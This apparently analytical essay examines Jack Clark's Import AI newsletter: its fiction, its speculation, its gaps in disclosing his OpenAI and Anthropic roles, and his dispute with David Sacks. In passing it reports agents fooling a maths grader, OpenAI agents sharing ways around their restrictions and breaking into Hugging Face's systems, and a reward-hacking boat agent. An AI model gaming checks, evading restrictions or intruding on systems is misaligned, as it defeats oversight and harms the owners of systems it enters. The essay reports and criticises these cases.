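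Two issues later, in #377, Clark praised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for stating bluntly that it wants governments to shut down the development of frontier AI. He told readers that he spends much of the newsletter being publicly confused or unsure about policy, partly in reaction to people who make overconfident statements about things they haven't thought hard about. He promised to try to write his own position just as bluntly.

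## How does Clark mix reporting, speculation, fiction and his own stake?

Clark writes in the first person, and regular readers come to know him fairly well. He opens the #479 item on conflict in space by explaining that when he is sad he plays music by people sadder than he is, such as Radiohead, Neil Young and, for very dark moments, Bill Callahan. He then turns to lasers that dazzle satellites and to nuclear weapons in orbit. The aside is funny, and because readers know his mood, they can take it into account when he describes "ugly, frightening stuff".

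Clark often says when he is guessing. In #59, from September 2017, he suggested that Microsoft would give better cloud performance to software that used a format it had developed with Facebook, and called this "pure speculation on my part". In the next item he told readers to take about 10% off a lipreading system's score because the test videos had plain backgrounds, and said that this figure was also a guess. He also doubted that AI could predict share prices, and gave his email address in case he was wrong.

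In #17 Clark attacked a paper from Shanghai that claimed to infer criminality from photographs of faces, and offered to print replies from anyone who thought he was wildly wrong. A week later he reported that some readers thought the experiment was worth running, and replied that he would want the researchers to say much more about its ethics. He doesn't ask for corrections in this way in #471 to #480, but he still changes his mind in public. In #476 he moves his best guess for when AI systems will be able to improve themselves without human help from 2028 to 2027.

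Two items about Google DeepMind, more than nine years apart, show how the tone has changed. In #29 Clark introduces a game in which AI agents gather apples and can stun each other. He claims to spend his own Sunday mornings "chasing my friend round an apple orchard" with a laser beam, and accuses DeepMind of spying on him. He writes almost nothing about how the agents behaved.

In #472 Clark covers an experiment in which DeepMind gave 71 mathematics problems to 100 agents. They had solved 37 when one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes agents had used the trick to "solve" the other 34. Clark gives the share of agents that cheated from the start (9%), hesitated and then cheated (5%), protested (24%) or never noticed (62%). He describes individual protesters under the heading "Conscientious objectors". Here, in 2026, he treats software agents rather like people,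 reversing his 2017 joke of treating a person as a software agent. He is also more worried than in 2017, though he follows "So far, so scary" with the hopeful idea that people could monitor the channels agents use to talk to one another.

Clark still makes jokes. His headline on Google's plan to put chips in orbit is "SPACE COMPUTERS! I REPEAT: SPACE COMPUTERS!" But he now rarely lets a joke replace the explanation.

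### How the stories work

Nine of the ten issues from #471 to #480 have a story, and eight of those stories have a date in the bracketed line at the top, from 2027 to the 2040s. Early stories usually gave a place as well as a year, such as an embassy in Beijing or a cybercafe in Ankara. In the recent ones, Clark more often pretends to quote a record made later. The recent stories also seem to share a future. Four mention "the uplift", apparently the period when machines overtake people, and three mention the Sentience Accords, an agreement on how people and conscious machines should treat each other. Clark doesn't fully explain either term.

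Clark usually shows this future through one person or machine. The story in #471 is five messages to a chatbot from someone whose country is at war. The person asks how to stop windows shattering and whether screwdrivers can be traded for food. The story is better because Clark leaves out the chatbot's answers.

The story in #28 (February 2017) follows a spambot hunter in 2023, whom Clark addresses as "you". It starts with the hunter's childhood spent watching ants, then explains that the bots have learned from years of conversation with people. Someone who has argued with a bot online for a year may well click on a link it posts. The hunter tries to study the bots in a simulated social network, but the simulation soon falls behind the real internet. At the end, with an election due the next year, the hunter suspects that some swarms have stopped taking orders from people.

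Clark did not yet list his inspirations, but two news items in the same issue resemble parts of the story. One covers CommAI, a Facebook project in which a program learns by exchanging messages with an environment that gives it feedback. The other covers training drones on both simulated and real data, which raises the problem that makes the hunter's model internet fail. The election probably came from the news too, since two months earlier Clark had written about fake stories in the 2016 US campaign. He added the fraud and the runaway swarms himself.

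Some of this later turned up in his reporting. In #472 Clark describes 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, where AI agents, apparently OpenAI's, shared answers and ways around their restrictions. The agents were cheating on a task that people had given them, not defrauding the public, but they had found a way to communicate that nobody intended them to have.

"Life as a beyond human form of sculpture", the story about the therapist machine in #480, has no hero and hardly any events. Clark builds it from technical ideas. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of something, and t-SNE draws many such lists as a simple map, with similar things close together. The therapist sees each client's life as one of these maps and worries about people whose shapes are very small. Here Clark departs slightly from the real method, since the size of a cluster in a t-SNE map means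 very little.

The second therapist machine, which supervises the first, is based on research into using AI systems to check other AI systems. Its "translucent" brain is an idealized result of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Clark plausibly adds that if machines report on machines that report on machines, people eventually can't follow the reports. He solves this with a human profession that studies the supervisor. Its members also adjust the machine, and their changes reach the public through the therapists, so people reshape one another through the machines. Researchers have nothing like a machine that can see and reshape a whole life, and Clark doesn't say whether anyone should want one.

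The brackets and headings separate most of the fiction from the news, but the two sometimes mix. In the #473 story, set in 2032, Clark attributes remarks about AI and mathematics to the real mathematicians Cédric Villani and Terence Tao. The story has no "Read more" line, so readers may not know whether the remarks are real quotations. He also ends a news item in #476 by imagining machines "laboring out in the deep black" of space and wondering why they should obey people, in a sentence that could open a Tech Tale if it had a date in brackets.

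Clark explains why he values fiction in two notices about a public conversation with the novelist Robin Sloan in September 2026. In the first he calls imagined futures a mirror to the present. In the second he says technologists "criminally underrate" the arts as a way to think carefully about what technology does to the world. He particularly liked Sloan's idea of reading the Hugging Face hack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, as a play made of the agents' dialogue. His remarks are about the arts in general, but they fit his own stories, such as the one about the therapists, where he can follow a problem of oversight further than he could in a paper.

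### When the essay takes over

Clark puts an Import A-Idea essay at the front of the issue, with no deck line, "Read more" line or "Why this matters" passage. *Import AI 410* (2025) opens with one on "eschatological" AI policy, the work of people who think AI could literally end the world. Five ordinary items and a story follow it.

Clark asks readers to imagine a senior policymaker's morning. There is a land war in Europe, prices may rise, the US and China are heading for a collision, and seventeen groups are planning attacks. Then an earnest young person with a PhD arrives to say that something like a god is coming in two years. The policymaker's experts disagree about whether AI is dangerous or even real. Every response has a drawback: export controls anger a large industry, new government institutes take staff from other work, voluntary agreements require negotiating with better-informed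 companies, and passing laws uses up political favors. If all of it succeeds, the policymaker's reward is having prevented a disaster that most people never expected.

This is one of Clark's best pieces, because he makes both people in the conversation sympathetic without pretending that either has an easy answer. He warns that companies send far more people to a negotiation than a government can, and that they try to bend new rules to their advantage. Oddly, he doesn't mention that he is a senior policy official at one of those companies.

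In the lecture in #477, Clark made a bolder claim to a larger audience, telling economists, bankers and officials at the IMF meeting that the singularity had begun. He supported this with test scores, including a rise from 8% to 67.7% in under two years on Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from many subjects. His best evidence was TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished physics problems. After some answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra contradicted the experts' answers, the experts found errors in their own calculations, and the model's score rose to 49 out of 50.

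From there he argued that science at the frontier requires creativity, so systems that succeed at it should succeed at much else, including AI research. This is the weakest step, because physicists had already chosen the problems and worked out answers, and choosing a good problem is a large part of creative research. A few months earlier, in #467, Clark had taken two failed research projects as a sign that AI systems lacked this ability, but he left them out of the lecture. He also cited "our own modeling" in which US output reaches $44 trillion by 2030 if AI can do a broad range of tasks and spreads quickly, but gave no estimate of how likely that is.

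Clark advised building laboratories, robots and power supplies, making rules for AI companies, and showing restraint. The roles he gives himself in the introduction, as narrator, agent and translator, don't always fit together. A narrator can describe AI development from outside, but Clark helps run an AI company, and as a translator he advises the people who make rules for the industry. He says he is trying to be clear about his "own culpability", but doesn't say what he might be culpable for. He also promised to write more about the risks in coming issues, but #478 to #480 have no essay on them.

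### What Clark discloses

Clark has had this conflict of interest almost from the start. In #4, in August 2016, he announced that he was joining OpenAI as strategy and communications director, a job that "basically entails explaining AI to the world", and that he would continue the newsletter in his spare time. He disclosed the job promptly and clearly, but it had much the same purpose as the newsletter.

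While he worked at OpenAI, Clark often reminded readers of it. When he worried in #17 that companies were emptying universities of AI researchers, he added that OpenAI was "guilty of this as well". He opened #19 with a warning in capitals that he was breaking protocol to announce an OpenAI product, Universe, which trained AI agents on games and websites. He then argued that such environments had become more important than fixed datasets. The warning was an excellent disclosure, but readers had only his word for an argument that suited his employer.

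He is less careful about Anthropic. Issues #471 to #480, excluding #477, contain 44 items. At least ten mention the company or one of its models, and Clark doesn't say in any of those that he works there. In #478 he adds three exclamation marks to a Claude score. In #475 he discusses a poll in which 61% of Americans said voluntary promises by AI companies were not enough, and names Anthropic among those companies as if he had no connection with it. In #471 he in effect recommends an Anthropic product when he advises readers to think through the next two years with "an LLM like Fable".

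The omission matters more when Anthropic is the source. In #410, Clark says the International Energy Agency's forecast for data centers is probably too low, and his first evidence is Anthropic's submission to the US government. The agency expected worldwide capacity to grow by about 125 gigawatts by 2030, while Anthropic said the US alone would need about 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 to train frontier models. Anthropic was asking the government to plan for more power, so Clark should have warned readers about its estimate. In the next item, he is careful to say that an Anthropic researcher had worked on another project "in a personal capacity".

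Clark's choice of subjects could also look partisan. None of the 44 items is mainly about Anthropic, and the three mainly about OpenAI all concern agents that got around its controls or could have done so. But these were serious matters, and in #471 Clark quotes two other writers who found the Hugging Face incident alarming. He also reports rivals' successes: GPT-6 Astra is the top model in his items on visual reasoning and real-time tasks, and it features prominently in the Bangkok lecture. The problem seems to be poor labelling more than slanted scores.

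### The quarrel with David Sacks

The best-known attack on Clark's writing followed *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), an essay in #431. The essay compares the public to a child who sees shapes in the dark. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but with AI, Clark writes, the light reveals "true creatures". He says he is "deeply afraid" as well as optimistic, partly because Anthropic's tests of its new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had found more signs of situational awareness. Another reason was an AI agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game, which kept setting its boat on fire to collect points and never finished the race.

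Clark had given the essay as a speech to a sympathetic audience in Berkeley, and the style suits a speech better than a newsletter. He says in a preamble that his argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious, then writes that he is "sure" the pile of clothes is coming to life. In #29 he worried that people reacted so emotionally to AI safety that they ignored the research, but in 2025 he wanted people in AI to talk more about being anxious, excited and worried.

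David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, replied on X on 14 October 2025, the day after the essay appeared. He accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means bending regulation to serve a business, and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). The argument was partly about who should write the rules. Anthropic had opposed a plan to block state AI laws for a decade and was the only major lab to back SB 53, a California law that requires more openness from AI companies (Fortune, 2025).

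Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects and had supported SB 53 only because Congress was moving slowly. He argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups would help everyone, and compared them to the labels on food and medicine. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks was still making the charge in August 2026, after he had left the post.

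The essay gives Sacks a little support. Clark writes that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", and that people should have policy ideas ready for one. But he doesn't mention SB 53, and he calls for pressure on AI companies, including his own, to publish data about jobs, mental health and misbehaving models. A better version of the objection is that disclosure rules would add less work for Anthropic than for its less open rivals, if it already publishes much of this data. Anthropic would then have an interest in the rules even if Clark's fear is sincere.

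The accusation was not new. In #29 Clark had reported a complaint from Andrew Ng, then head of AI at Baidu, that people exaggerated the dangers of "evil AI" and so attracted money for organizations that promised to prevent it. Clark was working for OpenAI, which could be criticized on the same grounds, and he presented Ng's case fairly before defending safety research.

He has also admitted that talking about risk can be a way of handling the press. In his 2019 interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 to a manufacturer telling reporters "we've made a slightly leaky mower". Journalists thought the risks of AI got too little coverage, so OpenAI gave them a way to write about the subject, which he hoped would lead to a better discussion. The remark is compatible with sincere concern, but it also shows why a critic might see his talk of risk as a communications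 strategy.

Other readers thought the essay was sincere. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *We Turned the Light On—and the AI Looked Back* (2025), called it remarkable and unlike what tech leaders usually write. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #138 Part 2*, praised it as "a sincere, excellent speech". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, wrote that the idea that safety talk is only a commercial tactic is convenient for people who want AI to advance faster. All of them were responding to one essay and the politics around it. The newsletter's ordinary items, with their missing disclosures and frequent use of companies' own posts, better support the complaint that Clark is too close to the industry.

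### What an insider can add

Clark's job improves some of the coverage. The account of policy negotiations in #410 is convincing partly because he has taken part in such work. In the Bangkok lecture, he reported that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. Outsiders would struggle to obtain that figure, though it measures code rather than discoveries. He has also watched the field long enough to connect a burning boat in 2016 with a chatbot that flatters people in 2025.

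Some of the newsletter's quality doesn't depend on access. Clark was still a journalist in #4, where he announced his move to OpenAI. In that issue he explained a paper's new way to train neural networks by describing liquid that flows up through a stack of vessels and washes back down. Any careful reader of the paper could have written the passage. Access is also limited in what it can add, because an insider can't print everything. Clark presumably knows a good deal about unreleased Anthropic models, but when one of them helped prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, he told readers only what the startup that used it had already published.
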